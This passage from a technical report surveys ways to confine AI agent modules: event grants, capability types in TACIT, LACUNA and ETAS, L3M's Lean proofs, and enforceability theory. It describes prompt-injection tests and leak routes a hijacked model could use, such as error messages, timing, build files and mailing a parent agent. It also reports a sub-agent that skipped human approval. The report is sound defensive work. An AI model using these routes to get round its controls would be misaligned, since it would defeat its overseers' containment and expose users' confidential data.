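### Updates and changing needs

An approval is valid for one binary, one grant and one version of the host. If any of them changes, the host has to run the procedure again, although a person needs to look at the result only in some cases:

| Change | What the host does | When a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A new build of the module | runs the whole procedure on the new file | if the build fails |
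| A new entry in kind_of | keeps existing approvals, since no approved module imports the new function | if a module is to use it |
| An entry removed from kind_of | refuses modules that import the function | if the work still needs doing |
| A function that now does more than before | withdraws approval from every module that imports it | always |
| A shorter grant | stops the module and checks it against the new grant | if the module fails |

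McCann's system handles the middle cases in a similar way. It stores approved hashes so it doesn't have to check a module at every start, and discards them whenever the whitelist's version changes. A change in what a function does is harder to catch, because its name stays the same. McCann suggests including hashes of the runtime and the interpreter in the records as a future improvement. Until a host does something similar, its developers have to change the version number by hand whenever they alter a function.

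A new build can pass the check and still be harmful. The imports show which kinds of events a module can emit, but the new Extractor might put different text into its ModelCall events. A company that cares about such changes also has to review the code.

Fixing grants before linking can also cause delays when the work changes. Suppose a large supplier stops attaching its invoices and sends links to them instead. A module now has to fetch web pages, but none has HttpGet. For Extractor to do it, its author must produce a build that imports http_get and declare the new kind, and the company must approve a longer grant. Installing the new build is quick (on Zhang and colleagues' phone, replacing a plugin typically took a third of a second), but the company's decision may take days, and the supplier's invoices go unprocessed in the meantime.

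A system that fixes more in advance is even slower to change. In FreeForm Harness, the descriptor formats and the rules for checking descriptors change only with a new release of the app. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, six of 50 requests ended without a plugin. This could happen because the phone lacked the required ability, the app lacked a declaration that Android requires, or the system refused on principle.

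A host could avoid the wait by asking the accountant to extend a grant while the module runs, but a hostile email could then trigger the request, and she would have to decide in the middle of other work. Reviewers may also be tempted to grant HttpGet to every module in advance to avoid future delays, which removes the protection before anyone needs the feature.

Putting the new work in a new module is usually better. A small module, Fetcher, could have HttpGet and TextReady in its grant and contain no language model. Inbox would use a new event kind to pass it any link to the supplier's own website, and Fetcher would pass the page's text to Extractor. The company would have to review one short module and a small change to Inbox, while Extractor would keep its old binary and two-entry grant.

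## Checking grants in the compiler

An import check treats a module as a single block. If Bookkeeper imports ledger_post, any code inside it can post to the ledger, including a third-party date-formatting library copied into the module. The check also can't show where data goes between one permitted event and the next. A compiler can help with both problems because it works on the source code, in which every function and value has a type.

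A type describes the values that an expression can have. A function of type Invoice -> Text takes an invoice and returns text. If a program passes it a date, the compiler reports an error and produces nothing to run. An ordinary function type describes only the input and output, so this function might also send mail. Some languages therefore include a function's possible effects in its type. The compiler then reports a type error if the program uses a function that sends mail where no mail is allowed, just as it does for the date.

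### Wyvern's modules

*A Capability-Based Module System for Authority Control* (Melicher, Shi and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to whole modules in the research language Wyvern. A Wyvern module is an object, and a reference to it is a capability. If Bookkeeper needs the ledger, it must take the ledger as a parameter, and whoever creates Bookkeeper decides which ledger to supply. The language marks the types of objects that give access to something sensitive, so a reviewer can find every such object that enters or leaves a module by reading only the module's interface.

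Melicher and colleagues proved that these limits hold in a small mathematical model of the language. They count as authority only what a module can use directly. If Bookkeeper holds a wrapper that can add entries to a file but not delete them, it has authority over the wrapper but not the file. Authority in this sense is closer to permission than to everything a module can cause.

A Wyvern type shows that an object gives access to something sensitive, but it doesn't list what. To check that one function inside Bookkeeper uses the ledger and never the mailbox, the compiler needs types that name particular capabilities.

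### Capture sets

The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that puts these names in types. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues use it to control agents in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). In their system, TACIT, the agent's language model writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools one at a time. TACIT compiles the program and runs it only if the compiler accepts it.

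The type of each value includes a capture set, which lists the capabilities that the value might use. For functions, Scala writes the set next to the arrow:

| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `Invoice -> Text` | no capabilities |
| `Invoice ->{ledger} Text` | the ledger |
| `Invoice ->{ledger, mail} Text` | the ledger and outgoing mail |
| `Invoice => Text` | any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is called pure. The program can use a function wherever its capture set is a subset of the set allowed there, so a pure function fits in all four rows. The host makes the same comparison between a module's imports and its grant, but the compiler makes it for every function. Like any sound analysis, capture checking may overestimate capture sets.

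### Pure functions over classified data

TACIT returns a program's printed output to the language model that wrote the program. If the model runs in the cloud, printing a confidential invoice sends it to the model's provider. Odersky and colleagues assume that this model may be actively hostile. They trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the runtime and, optionally, a second language model on the company's own computers.

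The library puts the text of sensitive files in a container called Classified. The agent's program can't take the text out, but it can pass a function to the container's map method, which applies the function to the text and puts the result in a new Classified container. Because map accepts only pure functions, the function can't send the text anywhere.

The compiler would accept this program, which shortens an invoice:

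```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  val invoice = readClassified("/invoices/march.txt")
  val start = invoice.map(text => text.take(200))
  println(start)
}
```

Taking the first 200 characters needs no capability, so the function is pure. The last line is also harmless, because a Classified value prints as `Classified(****)`. The compiler would reject the next program:

```
requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
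  val invoice = readClassified("/invoices/march.txt")
  invoice.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Printing requires an output capability, which Scala passes to println automatically. If that capability is named io, the printing function inside map has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, where Unit means that it returns no useful value. The set {io} is not a subset of the empty set, so the compiler rejects the whole program. In the researchers' tests, one agent tried to print a GitHub access key from inside map, and another tried to write classified text to a file from there. The compiler stopped both. Opening a new file system or network connection inside map also fails, because the functions for opening them require io too.

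The agent can still pass the invoice's container to the trusted local model, which returns a summary in another Classified container. When the program prints the summary, the accountant sees the text on her screen through a separate channel, but the cloud model receives only `Classified(****)`. The summary stays in its container if the conversation continues. Some other systems label sensitive data while a program runs but lose the label once the text enters a model's conversation.

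### Capabilities that expire

A module normally keeps its event grant for as long as it runs. A TACIT program receives a file system capability only for the block of code after requestFileSystem. It might try to keep the capability by returning a function that uses it later:

```
val readLater = requestFileSystem("/invoices") {
  () => access("/invoices/march.txt").read()
}
readLater()
```

The returned function's capture set would have to include the file system capability, whose name has no meaning outside the block. The compiler therefore finds no valid type for readLater and rejects the program. The same rule applies if the program tries to pass the function out of the block in a list or an outside variable. Text from a file can leave the block because it holds no capability.

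Type checking does not catch every violation. If a program requests access to /invoices and then tries to open /payroll, it still compiles, but the library stops it at run time. The library also checks web addresses and commands against the lists the program requested.

### Safe mode

Full Scala has features that can remove a capability from a type, so TACIT compiles agents' programs in a restricted "safe mode". It has six restrictions:

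| Restriction | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| no unchecked type casts or pattern matches | a program could declare that a function which sends mail is pure |
| nothing from Scala's caps.unsafe module | a program could switch off tracking for a value |
| no @unchecked annotations | a program could suppress some of the compiler's checks |
| no reflection, which finds functions by name at run time | a program could call functions that the compiler never examined |
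| capture checking and null checking always on, with changes to variables tracked | a function inside map could store secret text in an outside variable |
| global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves | a library function could print without a capability |

Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because dividing by zero or running out of memory can cause one almost anywhere. An exception's message could contain secret text, so TACIT catches exceptions and turns them into ordinary values, which it can put in a Classified container.

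Library authors can exempt their own code from these rules with the annotation @assumeSafe. For example, a function that remembers earlier results needs a hidden variable, which safe mode would forbid. The compiler does not verify that such code is harmless, so everything with this annotation belongs to the trusted base.

### How TACIT did in tests

Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 user tasks with each of 10 injected instructions and added 11 requests in which the user tries to get the secrets. They ran these 131 trials on two models, with and without the Classified container. A trial counts as secure if no secret appears in the agent's output.

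| Model | Trials | Secure with Classified | Secure without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injected instructions | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| | all 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injected instructions | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| | all 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests. Without the types, injected instructions succeeded only three times, all against MiniMax M2.5, so the test could show little improvement against outside attackers. Zero leaks in 131 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The trials mainly show that the implementation matches its description. The argument from types is a better reason to expect no leaks, because it also applies to untested programs.

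The protection didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2 per cent of the 120 user-task trials with Classified and 83.3 per cent without it. MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without. Claude's 83.3 per cent may be an artefact, since it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection with tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. An attack succeeded in one of 1,926 trials across two models. In that trial, the user asked the agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained a planted recommendation for another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the second hotel as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues reasonably say that this is not a flaw in the type system,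 because the rules allow public reviews to reach the user.

They describe TACIT's share of completed AgentDojo tasks as comparable to that of CaMeL, a system that tracks the origin of data while a program runs. This is generous for o4-mini-high, one of the two models tested, with which TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four areas. In office work, TACIT completed 52.9 per cent of tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were close except in travel, where CaMeL completed almost nothing.

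To find out whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at their work, the researchers used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 | 45.2 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 | 61.0 | 75.1 | 77.5 |
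| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 74.6 | 75.5 |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 per cent with TACIT and 43.3 per cent with ordinary tools, a difference of five faults. On τ²-bench, between 0.3 and 7.9 per cent of the programs had to be retried, usually once.

These results show that models can write Scala well enough. They show less about whether models can work within tight limits, because the published function signatures for the airline and retail tools list no capabilities. The small gains probably come from clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages, as the researchers suggest.

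### What TACIT does not prevent

One of the three limits that Odersky and colleagues name is timing. A pure function's running time can still depend on the secret text, so measuring that time reveals something about the text. Their example leaks a single bit, but a program that repeats the process could leak more.

The compiler also doesn't check whether a permitted result is correct. An agent that misreads an invoice and records 9,000 euros instead of 900 hasn't broken any rule about capabilities.

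The third limit is probably the most serious in practice. The compiler can't check what an outside command does once a program starts it, so the only protection is the list of permitted commands. The researchers recommend listing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. One of their examples of a safe command is sbt, which builds Scala projects. But sbt runs build instructions from the project's own files, so an agent that is allowed to edit those files and run sbt can run any code. Granting both ApplyPatch and RunUnitTest creates the same problem.

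### LACUNA: checking code as it appears

A TACIT agent sends complete programs to a server. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the language model inside the program instead. Five of the paper's six authors also worked on TACIT. A programmer writes a call such as `agent[Invoice]("find the supplier, amount and due date")` at the point where the program needs an invoice. When the program reaches this call:

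1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the required type, the surrounding source code, and the names and types of the variables available there.
2. The model writes a fragment of Scala.
3. LACUNA inserts the fragment into the surrounding code in place of the call.
4. The Scala compiler checks the result with the same settings as the rest of the program.
5. If the compiler accepts the fragment, it runs. Otherwise the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

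The fragment can use only what hand-written code could use in the same place. With capture checking and safe mode on, the variables and functions in scope act as its grant. If no capability for mail is in scope, a fragment that tries to send mail doesn't compile, even if the model wrote it by following malicious instructions in an invoice. The programmer can also give the fragment file access in one phase and network access in another, without giving it both at once.

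The compiler accepts or rejects each fragment as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its fragment subtracts 50 but returns a sentence, so the compiler rejects it. The subtraction never runs, and the balance stays at 100. In Python, which doesn't check types in advance, the subtraction would run before Python raised the error.

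LACUNA also makes classified data more useful by letting a function inside map call the trusted local model, which reads the text and writes a fragment suited to it. The compiler requires this fragment to be pure too, so the fragment can't send the text out.

LACUNA's test results are weaker than TACIT's. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0 per cent of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0 per cent with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is large, although Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved 29.1 per cent with LACUNA and 33.2 per cent with ordinary tool calls. In the telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89 per cent of the smaller model's code fragments. The rejected code did no damage, but most of the model's turns in those tasks achieved nothing.

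In the researchers' version of AgentDojo, eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded. The researchers point out that the protection is only as tight as the scope the programmer provides, and that an attacker can still get a model to misuse a capability its task requires. Event grants have the same weakness.

### ETAS: effects and their order

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new language for agent systems. Its types are closer to event grants than Scala's capture sets are, because they list named operations, such as Repo.read, rather than particular objects. The compiler combines the operations of everything a function calls and reports an error if any are missing from the declared list.

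ETAS can also restrict the order of operations. One reason to want this is a fault that a user reported in goose, an open-source agent. The main agent needed a person's approval to use certain tools, but a sub-agent it started ran one of them without asking. In ETAS, the rule that approval must come first would be part of the function's declared interface, and the compiler would check any sub-agent the function calls against it.

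Suppose an accountant must approve each invoice before Bookkeeper posts it. Bookkeeper's function could look like this:

```
spec AskFirst = Approval.request >> Ledger.post;

flow enter(inv: Invoice) -> unit
    ![Approval.request, Ledger.post] ~ AskFirst {
  if perform Approval.request(inv) {
    perform Ledger.post(inv);
  }
}
```

The list after the exclamation mark gives the operations that the function may request from the host. AskFirst requires an approval request before any posting. To check this, the compiler works out A, a set that includes every sequence of requests the code can make, and compares it with P, the set of sequences that the rule permits:

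Pref(A) ⊆ P

Pref(A) contains every beginning of a sequence in A, because the program might stop at any point. The comparison can turn out in several ways:

| What the code may request | Result |
|---|---|
| an approval, then perhaps a posting | the compiler accepts it |
| a posting, then an approval | the compiler rejects it |
| either order, depending on a branch | the compiler accepts it but adds a check at run time |
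| one approval, then a hundred postings | the compiler accepts it |

As the last row shows, the rule requires only one approval request before the first posting, not one for each invoice. It does not check the accountant's answer, which the "if" in the function above does. Tan and colleagues leave it to the host to check that the consent covers the invoice being posted.

A request that reaches the host goes ahead only if the operation is on the function's list and the host's grant allows it. The grant can depend on the arguments and on everything that has happened so far, which the compiler can't know in advance.

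ETAS also tracks simulated operations. A company testing Bookkeeper might replace Ledger.post with a stand-in that changes nothing. In most languages with effect types, the posting would then disappear from the function's type, and a version that posts without asking could pass every test. ETAS removes the posting from the list of requests to the host but keeps it in A, so the compiler still finds the violation.

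The paper proves that a program's requests stay within A and its completed operations stay within the declared list. The proofs assume that every outside effect goes through the host and that the host's own functions have no unreported effects. In small tests, the compiler accepted two correct sample programs and rejected four faulty ones, and a coding agent with scripted model replies behaved as expected in ten scenarios. The tests did not include attempts to break the system.

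Tan and colleagues had an agent that answers financial questions revise its own code over five rounds. The compiler checked each new version against limits that the revisions couldn't change. The agent's accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.9 per cent, so fixed limits need not stop an agent from improving its own code.

### What types add and what they cost

Capture checking adds control over where data goes inside a module. Suppose a module must read confidential contracts and send prompts to a cloud model. Its event grant and sandbox must allow both, so neither can stop it from copying contract text into a prompt. If the contract text is marked as Classified, the compiler can prevent this, because the function that sends prompts accepts only ordinary text. A reviewer then needs to examine only the host functions that accept classified data, not the module's code.

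The main drawback is the limited choice of languages. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in types, and the feature is still experimental. ETAS is a new language with a prototype compiler. A company using TACIT also needs the TACIT library, which is about 1,000 lines, and a few hundred lines of function signatures for each area of work. The signatures are roughly as long as the tool descriptions they replace. Compiling a typical program takes less than a second.

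An import check works on a compiled file from anyone. Capture checking needs the source code, so the company has to compile the module itself or trust whoever did. Capture checking therefore suits modules that an agent has just written, but not a plugin from a vendor who keeps the source secret.

Capture checking enlarges the trusted base too, because it relies on a compiler, whereas an import check needs only a short program that reads a list. One mistake in the compiler's type rules could let a secret out. The core rules of capture checking have machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own. LACUNA also keeps the compiler running inside the program. Keeping the sandbox and the import check as well is sensible, so that a compiler bug doesn't give a module new kinds of event.

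The invoice assistant probably doesn't need types. Bookkeeper reads a ledger that may contain salaries, and it could copy a salary into PaymentNoted, which Notifier then emails. If LedgerRead returned classified entries, the compiler would prevent this. But the answer to "is this invoice a duplicate?" would be classified too, and Bookkeeper couldn't act on it without another trusted function. The DuplicateCheck event would solve the problem in any language. Types are worth the trouble when a module has to work on the confidential text itself, especially if an agent writes a new program for each request and nobody has time to read them all.

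## What an event grant guarantees and how to test it

An event grant guarantees only that every event a module emits is of a kind in the grant, whatever code the module contains. The proof is short and depends on six assumptions about the host, which a company can test.

### The guarantee and its proof

A run is the sequence of events that the host accepts: e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. An attempt that the host refuses doesn't count as an event. If sender(e) is the module that emitted e, and G(m) is module m's grant, then in every run and at every position i:

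kind(eᵢ) ∈ G(sender(eᵢ))

The proof is by induction. It shows that a statement is true before the first event and that no event can make it false. The statement has three parts:

- Every event so far had a kind in its sender's grant.
- The grants are still the ones the company set.
- Apart from helpers, each module has functions only for the kinds in its grant.

Before the first event, the first part is true because there are no events yet. The other two are true because the host has just linked each module to exactly the functions its grant allows.

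Now suppose the statement is true after n events, and module m emits another. A module can affect the outside world only by calling a host function, and it cannot access another module's memory to make that module call one. So m called one of its own host functions. That function emits events of a single kind, which is in G(m), so the first part is still true. The host then carries out the event or delivers it to another module. Events carry only data, so no module gains a function, and no event kind changes a grant, so the other two parts are still true. The proof also covers a run that never ends, because each event in it comes after a finite number of others.

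The parts about grants and functions are necessary. Suppose the host's developers added an event kind called GrantEdit. A module with GrantEdit in its grant could emit it without breaking any rule, add MailSend to its own grant, and then send mail.

If a host looks up each event's kind in G(m) at run time before accepting the event, the part of the proof about functions is unnecessary.

The guarantee does not mention arguments or results. A module that emits nothing satisfies it, and so does one that posts a false amount.

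### Testing the assumptions

The proof in *Certified Purity* depends on much the same conditions. A company can look for failures by writing a hostile test module and running it on a copy of the system:

| Assumption | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect is an event | try to open files and connections without the host, while the operating system records what the program does | the recording has an effect with no matching event in the host's log |
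| The host knows which module sent each event | have Extractor write "from: Notifier" in an event's data | the log names Notifier as the sender |
| Modules cannot write to each other's memory | fill one module's memory with a known pattern, and have another write wherever it can | the pattern changes |
| Each function has the right kind in the host's table | call each function once and record its effects | a helper has an outside effect, or a function has an effect of another kind |
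| No module can change a grant | try to reach the stored grants with every event kind that writes something | the hash of the stored grants changes |
| No module contains native code | submit a module with a native library, and another that tries to load one while it runs | the host links the first, or the second loads its library |

The first assumption in the table is the hardest to test, because somebody has to think of every route. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The rule works only if its definition of sending includes every way to send, and some of these may be hidden deep in the program. In the invoice assistant, the host might email a crash report to its developers whenever a module fails. If the report includes the module's last error message, Extractor can send out an invoice's text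 by putting it in an error message and crashing.

The host's own check is easier to test, since the list of kinds is finite. The assistant has four modules and nine kinds, which makes 36 combinations. For each one, the company can build a test module that has the real module's grant and imports one function. The host should link eight of these modules and refuse the other 28. Another 12 tests cover the receive lists, where the host should deliver three events and withhold nine. These 48 tests are worth repeating whenever the host or the WebAssembly runtime changes. They cover every entry in the two lists, whereas a test module that tries to escape its sandbox and fails rules out only the attempts it made.

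### "Never" and "eventually"

The guarantee has the form "this never happens". Schneider explains why a company can't get a guarantee of the form "this eventually happens" in the same way. He considers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It is possible to judge each run by itself, without knowing what would happen in other runs.
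- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. "Extractor never emits MailSend" is one, because a single run is enough to judge it, an email can't be unsent, and the violation is visible as soon as Extractor emits the event.

"Bookkeeper eventually posts every genuine invoice" is not a safety property. However long Bookkeeper has waited, it could still post the invoice next, so the host can never conclude that the rule has been broken. Stopping Bookkeeper wouldn't get the invoice posted. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing that service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

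If Bookkeeper must post each invoice within an hour, the host can detect a missed deadline but cannot prevent one, because it cannot stop the clock. It could enforce a limit on the number of steps by stopping the program before it exceeded the limit. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this difference into the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The assistant's host can prevent a MailSend but can only observe that an hour has passed. It can still tell the accountant about the late invoice, which is probably the best substitute for a guarantee.

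Rules about what information a module reveals don't meet the condition that each run can be judged on its own. Suppose Notifier writes "Please pay by Friday". Whether this reveals somebody's salary depends on what Notifier would have written if the salary had been different, and one run doesn't show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no mail from any module that has read the ledger, but this also blocks harmless mail. A compiler can examine all of a program's possible runs in advance, which is why TACIT's types can keep classified text out of a prompt when an event grant can't.

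Schneider describes rules as small machines that change state as events occur. The rule against sending after reading a file needs two states, one before the first read and one after. A grant needs only one, because the answer for LedgerPost doesn't depend on earlier events. This makes grants simple to check, but it also means that no grant can express a rule about order. A company can add a second monitor for such a rule without weakening the one that enforces the grant, because a program has to satisfy both.

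### Permission and authority

The proof covers a module's permission, which is what it may do by its own events, but not its authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. Miller and Shapiro drew this distinction in 2003, and Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, defined both terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, turned his definitions into mathematical ones, with several bounds for each. Koepe sets out four:

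| Bound | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Current | what an object may use or change now |
| Eventual | what it may come to use or change as this program runs |
| Behavioural | the same, for any program that fits a given description |
| Maximal | the same, for any program at all |

A module's permission under event grants is G(m) in all four rows, because nothing a program does can change the grant. With object capabilities, an object's permissions can differ between rows, because objects pass references to each other.

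Authority still differs between the rows, because it depends on the other modules' code. If Bookkeeper rejects every invoice without a matching purchase order, Extractor can do less to the ledger than if Bookkeeper posts whatever it receives. Working out exactly how much less requires analysing Bookkeeper, and repeating the analysis whenever its code changes. The maximal bound is much easier to find, because it assumes that a module may respond to any event it receives by doing anything its own grant allows.

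### Following events from module to module

Under that assumption, finding a module's authority is a matter of following events until they lead nowhere new:

```
influence(start):
    modules = {start}
    kinds = empty set
    waiting = [start]
    while waiting is not empty:
        take a module m out of waiting
        for each kind k in m's grant:
            if k is not in kinds:
                add k to kinds
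                for each module n that may receive k:
                    if n is not in modules:
                        add n to modules and to waiting
    return kinds
```

For Extractor, the calculation takes three rounds:

| Module examined | Kinds added | Module added |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | ModelCall, InvoiceFound | Bookkeeper |
| Bookkeeper | LedgerRead, LedgerPost, PaymentNoted | Notifier |
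| Notifier | MailSend | none |

Extractor may emit only one kind of event with an outside effect, ModelCall, but it can influence four: ModelCall, LedgerRead, LedgerPost and MailSend. It cannot influence MailRead, because Inbox receives no events from other modules, or HttpGet, because no module has it. The same calculation for all four modules gives:

| Module | Outside kinds it may emit | Outside kinds it can influence |
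|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 1 | 5 |
| Extractor | 1 | 4 |
| Bookkeeper | 2 | 3 |
| Notifier | 1 | 1 |

Inbox comes first in the chain, so a stranger's email can influence any module's outside effects. A reviewer who saw only Inbox's permission to read mail might think it the least important module to check.

The result is an upper bound on influence. If one module influences another's event, a chain of events must connect them, and the algorithm follows every chain the lists allow. It can overstate influence because it ignores the modules' code and so also follows some chains that never occur. The bound holds even if Bookkeeper's author replaces its code with hostile code.

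The algorithm can miss a connection that lies outside the host. If the company's language model provider lets its models search the web, a ModelCall can cause a web request even though no module has HttpGet. The host's function for ModelCall should therefore switch that feature off. Similarly, if Notifier can send mail to the address that receives suppliers' invoices, Inbox will collect that mail. This completes a cycle, so every module can then influence five outside kinds. The company should add a connection to the calculation wherever one kind writes to a place that another reads from. It can remove the mailbox connection by letting MailSend reach only staff mailboxes.

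The calculation is useful before any change to the grants, such as adding Fetcher, the proposed module that would follow links to suppliers' websites. If Inbox passes links to Fetcher in a new event kind, LinkFound, then Inbox can influence six outside kinds, including HttpGet, while Extractor can still influence only four. But if someone also lets Fetcher receive InvoiceFound, Extractor can influence five, and a model that has just read a stranger's invoice can influence which web pages the company requests.

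To test the result, the company can put an unusual word in a trial invoice and search every event for it. If the word turns up in an event that the calculation excludes, the lists are missing a route. Not finding the word proves less, since a module can influence another without passing on any text, for example by sending an event or holding it back.

### Why fixed grants keep the question easy

The algorithm looks at each entry in the grants and receive lists at most once. The assistant has eight grant entries and three receive entries, so the algorithm examines at most 11. A program with 1,000 modules and 20 entries per module would have 20,000, which is still very little work for a computer.

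The question becomes much harder when programs can change each other's rights. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied an access matrix with a finite list of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed series of operations that enter or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another user the right to read the file. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

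They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. Their proof makes an access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time:

1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape. Each subject owns the next, which puts the cells in order.
2. A right that a subject has over itself represents the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the machine's position and its current state.
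3. Each rule of the machine becomes a command that tests for a certain symbol and state, deletes them and enters the new ones.
4. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
5. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can always predict whether a right will appear. If one could, it could also tell for every Turing machine whether the machine will reach its final state, which is impossible.

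Restricting the commands makes the question answerable, though not always quickly. The last row of this table applies the model to event grants:

| What the commands may do | Can an algorithm always answer? |
|---|---|
| anything in the model | no |
| anything except create subjects or objects | yes, but probably too slowly for large systems |
| one operation each | yes, but probably slowly if the commands can be any of this type |
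| nothing, because the grants are fixed | yes, by reading the table of grants |

Harrison and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. It is still possible to prove that a particular system is secure, just as it is possible to design a programming language with an unambiguous grammar even though there is no general test for ambiguity. They also consider systems with one operation per command too limited to be realistic. Such a system cannot create a file and record its owner in the same command.

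*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, identifies and repairs two errors in the 1976 paper. The argument about systems with one operation per command relied on the false assumption that deleting a right could never matter. An argument that translated a question about one object into the general question was also wrong. The main result still stands, and Tripunitara and Li also proved it for a more natural version of the question, namely whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The original definition counts a right as leaked even if the cell had it at the start, lost it and then got it back.

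With fixed grants, modules have no commands for changing rights. Extractor's row stays the same no matter how many events occur, so anyone can see from it that Extractor will not emit MailSend. The company can still change a grant and link the module again, but it then has to repeat the calculation.

### L3M's machine-checked theorems

Some systems need more flexibility, for example because agents start other agents while they work. The host can then let rights shrink, but not grow, from one agent to the next. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that enforces this restriction and has computer-checked proofs of its main rules. The system is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, so the theorems concern checks in the code that runs, not a separate model. If a programmer breaks a proved rule, the system no longer compiles.

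When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of access the agent's grant allows, such as to certain folders or websites. Every function that accesses a file or the network requires the matching token as an argument, so a tool without a network token cannot fetch a web page, much as a module cannot call a function that the host never linked. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker has already taken control of the model through something it read, and examine what the model can then do.

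Their main theorems cover single checks, and each leaves something open:

| What the theorem proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | It covers only the path's text. L3M checks for links to other folders at run time |
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can extend its own | It does not cover later changes that a person makes |
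| L3M creates a token only if the grant allows it | The build process prevents forged tokens, but there is no proof that it does |
| A group of new agents cannot receive a larger budget than their parent has | It covers one round of lending, not later loans and repayments |
| A tool that an agent writes for itself uses only approved building blocks | It covers the ones the tool names directly, and trusts the code that loads the tool |
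| Under the default settings, a tool whose effects are neither reversible nor limited by a token always gets a review | The reviewer may still approve a harmful call |
| L3M can restore a file to its earlier contents | It assumes that Git, the program that stores the old copy, returns it unchanged |

Eisenach and colleagues proved with a counterexample that a descendant's rights can exceed the first agent's grant. A child may also receive access to its parent's own branches of the project, which the parent's stored grant does not list. The correct theorem limits a descendant's rights to the first agent's grant plus each ancestor's own branches and mail addresses, so a reviewer who read only the first agent's grant would not see everything a descendant may access.

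No theorem covers a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks work together but have not proved it, and nothing proves that a malicious tool can't affect the host while L3M loads it. The trusted base also includes Lean, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the model provider. A change that breaks a theorem stops the build, but an agent allowed to edit L3M's source could weaken the theorem instead. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the statements to be proved.

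L3M's theorems about grants limit what this report calls permission, although its slogan is "Capability grows; authority does not". By default, an agent may send mail to its parent. If the parent has network access and the child does not, the child can still mail the parent a request to fetch a page, and the parent's model may comply. The calculation for the invoice assistant would find this route. The sender's identity is reliable in L3M because the host fills it in and the function for sending mail has no argument for it.

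Eisenach and colleagues also suggest a way to narrow such a route without closing it. Suppose an agent has to act on bug reports that anyone can write. A small program gives each report to a new agent with no access to files or the network, and asks whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. The program turns every reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the first agent. A hostile report can then convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per question if the reply's timing reveals nothing, though it can still cause a wrong answer. For the same reason, events with a few fixed choices are better for the invoice assistant than events with free text, wherever the work allows them.

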